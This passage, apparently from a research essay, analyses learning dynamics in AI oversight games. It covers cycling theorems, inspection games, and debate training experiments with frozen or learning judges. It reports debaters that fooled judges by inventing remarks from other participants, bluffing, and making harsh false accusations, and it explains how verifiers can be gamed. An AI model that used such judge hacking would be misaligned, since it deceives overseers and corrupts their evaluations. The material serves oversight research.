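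Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, studied these rules in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, where both players use all their strategies. They proved that in continuous time almost every path of play is Poincaré recurrent, meaning it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the players use different penalties.

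The proof follows a cloud of starting points, measured by the differences between strategies' scores. Each player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponent's mix, so the cloud can stretch but never lose volume, and it cannot shrink to a single point. A certain measure of distance from equilibrium also stays constant, so the cloud cannot escape to infinity. Poincaré proved in 1890 that when a flow preserves volume and stays bounded, almost every starting point keeps returning close to where it began. The theorem does not limit how long a return takes.

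The invented debate game from the previous section has an interior equilibrium of 50% honest argument, 25% overwhelming detail and 25% emotive attack. Suppose both debaters start at 80%, 10% and 10% and follow the replicator dynamics. If h, o and e are the three shares, h²oe stays constant. The honest share falls to 20%, climbs back to 80% and falls again, averaging 50% over each loop.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that when a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, play approaches the set of strategies used at equilibrium and then wanders among them. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. The improved version of the debate game, in which honest argument beats emotive attack 51–49, meets this condition, so the same debaters would converge to complete honesty.

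Real training takes finite steps. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that with such steps multiplicative weights moves away from an interior equilibrium towards the boundary, where at least one strategy has a probability near zero. The result holds when the players use different step sizes, and even when those sizes decrease over time. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the result for constant steps. His proof tracks the quantity that stays constant in continuous time. Each finite step increases it by an amount that depends on how much rewards differ between a player's strategies. At an interior point, those differences are zero only if the point is an equilibrium. Smaller steps increase the quantity by less, but no step decreases it.

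Players that drift to the boundary may move away from it again. Cheung also showed that this happens in two-player zero-sum games whose only equilibrium is interior, if the steps are small enough. The probabilities of at least two strategies repeatedly fall below any threshold, however small, and then rise back above a fixed level. If honesty were one of those strategies, its probability would repeatedly fall almost to zero and then recover.

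Some related rules stop the rotation by predicting the opponent's next move. *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves that this works in zero-sum games when the steps are small enough.

### Why a strict equilibrium is different

A player who strays from a strict equilibrium earns less and so has reason to return. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) proved that follow-the-regularized-leader converges to an equilibrium from nearby starting points, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if and only if the equilibrium is strict. This holds even if rewards are noisy and each player sees only the reward for the action it took, provided the step sizes shrink fast enough to control the noise. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (2020) had already shown that only strict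 equilibria can be stable and attracting in continuous time.

An honest equilibrium can appear strict simply because the list of strategies is short. In the improved debate game, complete honesty is strict because the only alternatives are two kinds of deception. If the list also included arguing honestly without being able to expose lies, a debater facing an honest opponent could switch to that strategy and lose nothing. The equilibrium would then no longer be strict, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that training returns to it. This switch is the forgetting that Irving and colleagues described. The plateau of equally good strategies in doubly-efficient debate also keeps the honest equilibrium from being strict.

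Georgios Piliouras co-authored several of these results on cycling as well as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The two sets of results are compatible because the debate theorems concern whether an honest debater can win, while the cycling theorems concern what learners do in games whose equilibria are already known.

### An inspection game, step by step

The next, invented example has the basic conflict of a prover–verifier game. A prover can be honest or deceptive, and a verifier can check its claim or trust it. A check always detects deception. The table gives the prover's payoff first and the verifier's second.

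| | Verifier checks | Verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Prover is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Prover deceives | −2, −1 | +1, −4 |

Let p be the prover's honesty rate and q the verifier's checking rate. Deception earns the prover (1 − q) − 2q on average, or 1 − 3q, while honesty earns 0. Checking costs the verifier 1, while trusting costs it 4(1 − p) on average, so checking is better by 3 − 4p. The replicator dynamics are therefore

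p′ = p(1 − p)(3q − 1)

q′ = q(1 − q)(3 − 4p)

where the prime means the rate of change over time. Both rates stand still at p = 3/4 and q = 1/3, which is the game's only equilibrium.

The quantity 3 ln p + ln(1 − p) + ln q + 2 ln(1 − q) never changes along a path. It reaches its maximum only at the equilibrium, so players who start elsewhere can never reach the equilibrium. They follow closed loops around it, and small loops take about 8.9 units of time.

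Suppose the prover is honest 95% of the time and the verifier checks a third of the claims. The verifier finds too little deception to justify the effort of checking, so it checks less and less. Deception then becomes profitable, and honesty declines. The checking rate reaches its minimum of about 7% when honesty has fallen to 75%. More checking is now worthwhile, so the rate rises, but deception remains profitable until the rate is back to a third. By then honesty has fallen to about 42%. Checking continues to rise, to about 71%, and honesty recovers to 95%.

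The loop takes about 10.4 units of time. Honesty is above 90% for about a third of that time and below 60% for a little over a quarter, so a developer who stopped training at a random moment could easily get a prover in either range.

The probability of honesty, p, still averages exactly 75% over a full loop. The log-odds of checking, ln(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate 3 − 4p and return to their starting value at the end of the loop, so 3 − 4p must average zero.

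With finite steps the loops widen, consistent with the theorems. If both players use multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1, small loops grow by about 25% per revolution. In continuous time, making the verifier learn four times as fast halves the duration of small loops, but the prover's honesty in the example above still swings between 95% and 42%.

Raising the prover's penalty for a detected deception from 2 to 5 leaves the equilibrium honesty rate at 75% and lowers the checking rate from 1/3 to 1/6. Each player's equilibrium mix has to make the *other* player indifferent, so it depends only on the other player's payoffs. To raise the prover's honesty at equilibrium, the designer has to change the verifier's incentives. For example, reducing the verifier's loss from each check from 1 to 0.4 raises honesty to 90%, though the players still circle the new equilibrium.

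Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, study a game with the same incentives, in which citizens may commit crimes and inspectors may look for them. They add randomness by simulating finite groups whose members copy more successful peers. Chance eventually eliminates one strategy in each group, and it never returns because no one who uses it is left to copy. Under these conditions, heavy penalties do make crime more likely to die out. Penalties only a little above the gain from crime also work well, and intermediate penalties work worst.

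The extinction is permanent because of the copying rule, but something similar could happen in language-model training if a model almost stops producing a kind of argument that would now win. A cycle could then stall in either an honest or a dishonest phase.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, an older learning rule that George Brown proposed around 1950, shows more plainly how the players' average strategies can converge while their current strategies do not. Each player assumes that the opponent will choose each strategy as often as it has in the past, and plays the best response to that record.

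Suppose the writer, who hides an error in one of two chapters, and the checker, who can read only one, both start with chapter one and repeat their last choice whenever they are indifferent. After the first round, the writer uses chapter two for 6 rounds, chapter one for 14, then chapter two for 22, with each run lasting 8 rounds longer than the one before. At the end of the runs of 14, 22, 30 and 38, the writer's overall share of chapter one is 71%, 35%, 62% and 41%. The share is slowly approaching the equilibrium value of 50%, but in every round the writer picks a chapter with certainty instead of at random, so a checker who knew which one would win every time.

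Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these overall frequencies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but convergence may be very slow. Her argument implies that if the players have m and n strategies, the distance from equilibrium, measured in payoffs, shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) over t rounds. If each player has ten strategies, halving this bound takes 2^18, or about 260,000, times as many rounds.

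Robinson's theorem also covers the inspection game, although the game's payoffs do not sum to a constant. Fictitious play depends only on the players' best responses, and the inspection game has the same best responses as some zero-sum game.

In some games even the averages fail to converge, as Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 with an example that has three strategies per player. In a version adapted to oversight, a verifier picks one of three checks and a prover picks one of three tricks. The verifier earns 1 if its check matches the trick. The prover earns 1 if it plays trick two against check one, trick three against check two, or trick one against check three. For any other combination, both earn nothing.

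At the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Under fictitious play from most starting points, however, the verifier switches to the check that catches the current trick, the prover switches to the next trick, and the cycle repeats. Each stretch between switches is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the latest stretch always makes up a substantial share of the history. The averages therefore keep swinging, no matter how many rounds they cover.

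### Which oversight games are constant-sum

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Subtracting that total from one player's reward makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives, so the theorems above apply to both kinds of game.

Debate before a fixed judge is constant-sum when the reward is just the judge's decision. For example, the writer and critic in Kenton and colleagues' setup split the judge's votes. This is true no matter how bad the judge is, so the theorems don't show whether the equilibrium is honest. Extra rewards or penalties, such as a penalty for long arguments, can make the players' total reward vary.

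Many games with a trained verifier are not constant-sum, because both players can gain from the same outcome. In Anil and colleagues' game, both gain from a convincing message when the correct answer is yes. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover also shares an interest with the verifier, while their sneaky prover is much closer to a pure opponent.

In *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) extended the recurrence result beyond constant-sum games. They used a theorem that every finite game is the sum of a potential game, in which the players' interests align, and a harmonic game, in which they conflict. (This differs from the split into transitive and cyclic parts in the previous section.) Learning generally behaves well in potential games, but they proved that follow-the-regularized-leader is recurrent in harmonic games in continuous time. The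 inspection game is harmonic, which is why it cycles even though it isn't constant-sum (the players' payoffs sum to anything from −3 to 0).

A typical prover–verifier game probably has both parts, with cooperation over true claims and conflict over false ones. Neither result determines what happens in such a mixture. The shared interest could be strong enough to end the cycling, or the players could agree about true claims and keep cycling over false ones.

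### What the theorems leave out

Most of these theorems assume that a player can adjust the probability of each strategy separately. But each update to a language model's billions of weights changes its behaviour on many questions at once. Learning to refute one lie may help it refute others, or may damage an unrelated skill. The argument that a set of starting points keeps its volume does not carry over to such a network, particularly if the same network plays both sides. The analysis of GANs allows for arbitrary networks but covers only behaviour close to an equilibrium. The theorems therefore do not show that a debate run will cycle, but they do remove the reason to assume it will settle.

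The game may also change as trainers introduce new questions or replace the judge. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) varied the payoffs periodically while keeping the equilibrium fixed. Play remained recurrent in continuous time, but the average strategy could fail to converge to the equilibrium.

The recurrence theorems also assume exact rewards, but real training estimates them from a sample of games. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the xy game in continuous time. The players no longer move in neat circles, and their average squared distance from equilibrium grows without limit. In a comparison game with friction, the players stay near the equilibrium, at a distance that depends on the amount of noise.

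Noise tends to push players who mix among finitely many strategies toward pure strategies. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves that under persistent noise, every player in any such game comes close to a pure strategy in finite time. If the game has no pure equilibrium, play never converges. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for learners that take discrete steps and sample their actions. A noisy run may therefore jump irregularly between nearly pure strategies instead of following smooth loops like those in the inspection game.

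Step sizes usually change during training too, because language-model developers commonly lower the learning rate as a run proceeds and use optimisers that rescale the step for each weight according to its recent gradients. None of these theorems covers that rescaling. In the xy game with a falling learning rate, simultaneous steps still never bring the players closer to equilibrium, since each step multiplies their squared distance from it by 1 + η², where η is the current learning rate. The players keep circling if the learning rate falls slowly, but if it falls quickly enough, they stop wherever they are on the loop and the training curves go flat as if the run had converged.

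## Debate training against a fixed judge

The theorems leave open whether a real debate run would cycle. In most published runs, the judge is a language model whose weights never change, which removes one source of cycling. A judge that trained alongside the debaters could learn to detect a trick, lose that ability after the debaters stopped using the trick, and then be fooled when they used it again. With a fixed judge, the expected win rate between any two debater checkpoints stays the same throughout training.

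Freezing the judge leaves another source of cycling, because the debaters still learn from each other. The critic's best attack and the writer's best defence each depend on the other's current strategy, and in a constant-sum game, common learning rules can cycle. A fixed judge's blind spots also never get corrected, so freezing the judge somewhat reduces the risk of cycling but increases the risk of one-way drift into judge hacking.

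The order of speaking also matters. In the invented game with three styles of argument, both debaters chose a style without seeing the other's choice, and the equilibrium was a mixture of styles. In the 2026 runs, the critic reads the solution before replying. Such a game, if each turn has a length limit, always has an equilibrium in which neither player needs to randomise. In that equilibrium, the critic makes the most damaging reply to whatever it reads, and the writer submits the solution that best survives such replies. Training can still cycle if the critic loses the ability to answer a kind of solution it hasn't seen for a while, much as Irving and colleagues feared.

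### The Google DeepMind runs

The most detailed evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both writer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the frozen judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge solves about 67% of the validation problems. The debating model starts slightly below that score but soon overtakes the judge, so for most of training a weaker model judges a stronger one.

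Both players reason in private before they write. The judge sees only what they choose to show and has to decide whether the solution's final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training, one in which the judge sees the solution without a critique and one that replaces the judge with the correct answers. They otherwise used correct answers only to measure progress.

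| Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy declines |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

To track the judge, they calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient between its verdicts and the truth. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the judge does no better than guessing. They counted a falling correlation as reward hacking. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily, and the writer's reward kept rising while its accuracy climbed, peaked and declined. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer, reward rose less, and accuracy reached its peak later and stayed there.

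The writer that faced no critic learned to impersonate other participants. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types from the top. Letter 8 is typed by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The writer assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. It then invented remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge found the argument easy to follow. The real judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be typed or arrive at any point in the afternoon.

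With a critic in the game, the writer did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. A critique from 65% of the way through training shows the method working as intended. The writer had derived a lower bound for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that the quantity could not reach that bound, and the judge ruled against the solution.

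Debate's peak is only 2.1 percentage points above the single-player peak, which closes 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but note that this figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The shape of the curves matters more here. Training without a critic clearly drifts into judge hacking, while the debate runs don't clearly show any of the four kinds of failure.

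That result is based on four debate runs, each with a different setting. Three limited critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words, and the fourth used a different prompt for the critic. Because each setting was used in only one run, we can't separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. Kenton and colleagues report that the four runs behaved similarly and varied about as much as the three single-player runs, which differed only in their random seeds.

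Their main curves pool the four runs and smooth the results over neighbouring steps. If the runs had cycled with different timing, pooling would have flattened the swings. This is less likely because the individual runs look similar. They also saw no clear cycling when they played nearby checkpoints against each other. A later section examines that analysis.

### The lower learning rate

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable with two players. The xy game from the previous section suggests how this might affect players that rotate around an equilibrium. There, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.025 lowers the outward drift from 37% per loop to about 8%. But each loop takes about 250 steps instead of 63, so a run of the same length contains a quarter as many loops.

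A lower learning rate can therefore make training more stable and also make a cycle harder to see. A high learning rate can destabilise training with one player too, so having to lower it is not itself evidence of cycling. At the lower rate, though, a flat stretch of the debate curve is weaker evidence against cycling than an equally long one at the original rate. The writer also learns more slowly because half of each batch trains the critic.

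### Starting from a dishonest writer

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues prompted the writer to produce a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Early in training it mostly followed this instruction, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training on the reward then cancelled the prompt's effect. Accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in ordinary runs, and the writer's behaviour became indistinguishable from that of a writer with normal instructions.

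This is some evidence that training moves the writer towards correct answers even from a bad starting point. In a game where the players only cycle, a worse start would put them on a wider cycle. The test is mild, as the paper acknowledges, because the model already knew how to solve many of the problems and only had to learn to ignore an instruction. A habit of deception stored in its weights might be much harder to remove.

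Training did not correct the critic in the same way. When the critic was also told to mislead a weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept believing it. The writer's accuracy still improved.

### How the critic takes over

All the stable debate runs limited the length of critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that in the early runs without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem and the writer's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whatever the writer submits, right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward, so the writer has little to learn from.

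Kenton and colleagues also discuss a smaller concurrent experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge but the writer kept improving. Both debaters were copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the main judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an older set of competition questions that Kenton and colleagues consider too easy for the Qwen model. They suspect this is why the experiment limited each turn, including private reasoning, to 768 tokens (word fragments). In the longest format, the writer proposes a solution, the critic attacks it, the writer replies, and the critic speaks last.

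The share of correct solutions on held-out problems rose throughout the Qwen run. With the weak judge, the debate-trained writer's final share was between those of a writer that faced the judge alone and a writer trained on correct answers. But after about 50 steps of the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. With a stronger judge, a copy of the Qwen model itself, this decline was slower and smaller. The published curves come from one random seed.

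The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that the solution was incomplete or below the required standard. In the four-turn version, the critic often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in the final turn, when the writer could no longer reply.

Solutions improved even as the judge got worse at assessing them because the training method depends only on differences in score. It compares eight attempts at the same problem and rewards each according to how far it scores above or below their average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge at first accepts 85% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 55 percentage points. If harsh critiques cut those rates to 30% and 10%, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the gap is still 20 points. The writer keeps learning, more slowly, until the critic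 becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects nearly everything. The debate would then be uninformative, since neither the critique nor the verdict would depend on the solution.

### Last-mover advantage

The critic has a last-mover advantage because it can tailor its attack to the writer's solution, while the writer has to prepare for every attack the critic might make. In the two-chapter game from the first section, a checker who could see which chapter contained the error would win every time instead of half the time.

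In symbols, let J(s, c) be the probability that the judge accepts solution s after reading critique c. A critic that has read s chooses the c that makes J(s, c) smallest, so the best the writer can achieve is

max over s of [ min over c of J(s, c) ].

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its critique. If it had to commit to a critique first, the writer would do at least as well and usually better. This advantage is useful when it helps the critic find the one faulty step in a long argument. Kenton and colleagues point out that it makes debate conservative, because a solution has to withstand an attack designed for it. But if the judge is gullible, the critic can use the same advantage to find the most plausible false objection.

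The critic in the Qwen run has a further advantage because it speaks last, leaving the judge with an unanswered accusation. The critic's reward also depends only on persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, so it earns nothing by admitting that a solution is right.

### Why this is drift and not a cycle

A cycle needs countermoves like those in the inspection game. The Qwen critic would stop writing harsh critiques only if the writer found a kind of solution against which harsh critiques did worse than honest ones.

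The writer had little chance of finding a counter to the critic's denunciations, because it could not answer the critic's last statement and the judge never learned to discount strong language. If the judge accepts an emphatic denunciation regardless of the solution, denouncing is the critic's best response to every possible writer, and training keeps pushing the critic toward it. This fits the reported trend, in which the judge rejected a growing share of correct solutions as training went on.

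One run of about 100 steps cannot rule out a later reversal. For example, a writer might learn to warn the judge in advance about empty accusations, and the critic would then need a new approach. If that approach made the warnings pointless, the writer might drop them, and the critic could go back to making empty accusations. The strategies would then be cycling even though the judge was frozen.

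Training may also drift towards judge hacking because it carries over to new problems better than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a fifth of the problems and compared how well the results carried over to new ones. A writer trained on correct answers did noticeably worse on problems outside its training set, while the gap was much smaller for a writer trained to convince the judge. They suggest that mathematical skills are specific to certain problems, while a weakness in the judge may be the same everywhere. A trick that works on every problem receives reward in every batch, so training has many chances to reinforce it.

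### Balancing the players

Kenton and colleagues' word limit prevents the critic from using its most successful dishonest strategy. The prompt states the limit, and a critic that exceeds it loses reward in proportion to the excess. The limit applies only to the visible critique, so the critic can reason privately at any length. At 150 words, the highest limit they tested, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but the writer's accuracy stayed stable.

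A word limit also restricts honest critics, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, particularly to a weak judge. The judge could then accept a solution containing that error. Finding a workable limit took some trial and error, which is easier in mathematics because trainers can check the results against correct answers. On the tasks that debate is meant for, trainers might see the critic winning more often without knowing whether it was finding more errors or fooling the judge.

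Letting the writer reply is another way to offset the critic's advantage. Kenton and colleagues found that this made no difference with their standard judge. They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and accusing the writer of misreading the problem. When the writer could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate for longer, and the writer was nearly as accurate as in ordinary debate with the standard judge.

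The replies were unimpressive. The writer used capitals and bold type, as the critic had, and accused the critic in turn. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with the reply than without it, even though the exchange looks like the start of a contest in persuasion. Kenton and colleagues treat the result as tentative support for extra rounds.

Several other changes failed. Allowing draws gave results similar to or worse than training without a critic. Among methods without a critic, asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the writer number its steps and keep each one short lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterward.

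The Qwen experiment suggests two untested fixes to the rules. One is to penalize the critic heavily if the writer can show that a criticism is spurious. The other is to have both players submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither can respond to the other's. Simultaneous statements would remove the last-mover advantage, but they could bring back a reason to cycle, because when each player has to guess what the other will say, the equilibrium may be a mixture of strategies, as it was in the invented game.

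Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recommend rewarding critics for checks that could turn out to be false, such as a specific input on which a program should fail, rather than for general disagreement. They studied debates between models that were not being trained and found that a critic mainly helps by stopping the judge from rewarding bad answers. Judges failed most often when they accepted the first speaker's framing of the problem and checked only within it. As a safeguard, they propose testing the critic and judge on a small set of problems with known answers, and using debate only where the critic improves the verdicts.

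### Does the critic need to learn?

If the critic never changed, the two debaters could not keep adapting to each other, which would remove this source of cycling. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested how much an optimised critic contributes in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). The group used best-of-N, sampling many outputs and selecting those the judge scored highest, instead of training a model.

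For each question, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. With replies, this came to over 50,000 outputs and cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The main tests used 28 questions covering programming, visual grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

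The group could then simulate more or less optimisation by changing how strongly selection favoured high scores. Suppose someone draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the best. If rank N is the top score, the solution with rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50 and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of selection instead of 2%. Critiques are selected the same way, except that selection favours those that lower the judge's score. The group first worked out how each solution fared against the selected critiques, then used those results to select among solutions.

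Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval made the programming solutions more convincing but less accurate. This was a small-scale version of the judge hacking in the DeepMind runs. Adding an ordinary critic largely fixed the problem. Selecting the most damaging critiques then changed accuracy by no more than the margin of error in all three domains. A reply from the writer raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles and lowered it on formal proofs, but selecting the best replies also added little.

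The effect was small on average but varied between questions. Stronger selection of critiques helped on five of ten programming questions, where the critic could sometimes, but not always, work out a specific counterexample. It hurt on a question where even the selected critiques contained no valid counterexample. This supports the advice to reward specific checks, such as counterexamples.

Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary runs, training the writer against a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, and they concluded that the writer and critic need to learn together. The two results may be compatible, because best-of-N applies much less optimisation pressure than a long training run. It also selects among solutions to one question at a time, so it cannot develop a trick that works across all questions. A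 frozen critic and a frozen judge together amount to one fixed grader, and a writer with enough training may learn to fool that grader too. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that optimising the critic may matter only once the writer can exploit an ordinary one.

However, best-of-N doesn't test for cycling. It selects each side once from a fixed pool, and the writer's selection already accounts for the critic's, so neither side has to adapt to changes in the other. The method approximates good play but doesn't show whether two learners would reach it. If training requires a critic that keeps learning, trainers can't freeze the critic to stop the two sides from continually adapting to each other.

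### Two earlier projects

Two earlier projects trained debaters on questions about a story that the judge could not read. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reported that debaters based on Claude 2 became more convincing over 50 training steps, but found no strong link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. Another version of the experiment also trained the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model for two rounds against a fixed judge. The model's estimated win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Both projects estimated debaters' strength with Elo ratings, which cannot represent a cycle among checkpoints.

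### Accuracy is not honesty

These experiments measured whether answers were correct, how often the judge erred, and who won, but not whether the debaters were honest. In the two earlier projects, the trainers assigned each debater a side, so debaters regularly had to defend wrong answers whatever they believed. In the DeepMind runs, a solution counts as accurate if its final answer is right, even if the argument for it is a bluff. A writer could therefore alternate between sound arguments and bluffs without changing the accuracy curve.

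The DeepMind runs offer some evidence that the critic became less honest during training. Its standard prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues found the same adversarial behaviour under a prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution. In one late example, the writer correctly solved a logarithm problem and checked both answers. The critic called the solution wrong, citing a supposed contradiction in its treatment of a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

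Nobody measured which objections the critic believed, so it may have believed some of them. But at least some of the late objections were probably bluffs, since a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when rewarded directly for doing so.

An objection can also be false and still lead to the right verdict. One of Arcadia Alignment's programming questions involves a random walk that must visit every point of a network. A faulty solution gave an average of 6 moves for a walk on three points in a line, starting in the middle. In the critique that fully convinced the judge, the critic put the average at 4. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes 1 move to reach one end and then 4 on average to reach the other. The judge's verdict counts as accurate because the solution was wrong, even though the critic's calculation was wrong too.

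Kenton and colleagues deliberately allow the critic to be dishonest. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues for a client regardless of guilt, and they would keep only the writer's first solution once the model is in use. But the writer and critic share the same weights, and half of each training batch rewards the model for persuading a judge that a solution is wrong, whether or not it is. The runs do not show whether this training affects the model's honesty when it writes solutions or does other work, and Kenton and colleagues leave effects on deception to future research.

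The length of the runs also limits what they can show. The Qwen run lasted about 100 steps and Anthropic's lasted 50. Kenton and colleagues give progress only as a percentage of training. Their debate accuracy levelled off around 40% of the way through, so the flat stretch covers about 60% of the run. A cycle much longer than that could look like a plateau or a slow drift, and the lower learning rate would lengthen any cycle.

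## Training in which the verifier also learns

A verifier that trains alongside the prover can correct blind spots that a frozen verifier would keep. But the prover's best strategy then depends on what the verifier has recently learned and what it has forgotten.

### The pursuit, step by step

For example, a prover might write solutions to mathematics problems and earn reward when the verifier accepts them. If the verifier accepts solutions that leave out one of the problem's conditions, the reward reinforces that omission. The trainers then show the verifier such solutions, marked as wrong, and it learns to reject them. Leaving out conditions no longer earns reward, so the prover shifts to another error, perhaps false arithmetic in the last line, and the verifier starts training on arithmetic errors.

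If the verifier trains only on examples from the current prover, those examples no longer include any that leave out a condition. The verifier's training score then no longer depends on spotting that error, and its ability to do so can decay until the first trick works again.

Training doesn't have to cycle. The prover may run out of tricks that earn more reward than correct solutions, in which case training settles on correct solutions. Or the verifier may keep its old skills, so the prover has to find a new trick each time, which produces an arms race without repetition, like the succession of ring attacks on KataGo.

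Retraining the verifier also takes labelled examples, which are scarce on the tasks that oversight games are meant for.

### Which player commits first

Anil and colleagues first asked which equilibria are worth converging to, and then whether training converges. They want a verifier that is complete (some prover can always convince it of a true claim) and sound (no prover can convince it of a false one). Their eight orders of play differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem.

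| Order of play | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then problem | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Any of the four orders in which the verifier sees the problem before choosing | No | No | The verifier picks the right answer without checking anything |

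The last row looks odd because a verifier that could pick the right answer would need no prover. It arises because the theory lets the verifier choose any strategy after seeing the problem, so when the answer is yes, it can choose "always say yes". Training a neural network avoids this because one set of weights has to work for thousands of problems.

Training directly for a verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, because each verifier update has to account for how the prover would respond. Anil and colleagues instead trained the two networks in turn, hoping to reach a Nash equilibrium, since every verifier-first equilibrium in their game is also a Nash equilibrium. They then tested whether the equilibrium they reached was one of the good ones.

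The guarantee in the first two rows is also limited to provers that send a single message chosen without randomness, and verifiers that mix a given set of fixed rules. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, proved that it can fail once these restrictions are relaxed. In their counterexample, a valid way of checking exists, but a verifier-first equilibrium need not be valid, and a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. They also point out that training normally minimises a verifier's average error, whereas safety requires a low error on the worst input. A verifier can do well on average while a prover still fools it on a few problems.

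### A game in which gradient descent converges

Anil and colleagues proved that training converges in one small game, which they call the binary erasure channel. The prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and can send the verifier either that bit or a blank. The verifier receives only this message, and its goal is to name the bit correctly. The prover's goal is to get the verifier to answer 1 whatever the bit is.

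Let *a* be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and *b* the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. Otherwise it sends a blank. If both bits are equally common, the share of blanks that come from a 1 is

(1 − a) / (2 − a − b),

and a verifier that has caught up with the prover answers 1 to a blank with about this probability. When *a* and *b* are both 0.5, it believes half of the blanks. A prover holding a 1 then does better to send "1", which the verifier always believes, so *a* rises. A prover holding a 0 does better to send a blank than a "0", which the verifier never believes, so *b* falls. By the time *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, only one blank in eight comes from a 1. As *a* approaches 1, blanks become worthless, and the verifier answers 1 only when it receives the proof.

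Neither of the prover's incentives changes direction during training. In the inspection game, by contrast, each player's incentive reversed whenever the other crossed a threshold, and these reversals produced the loops.

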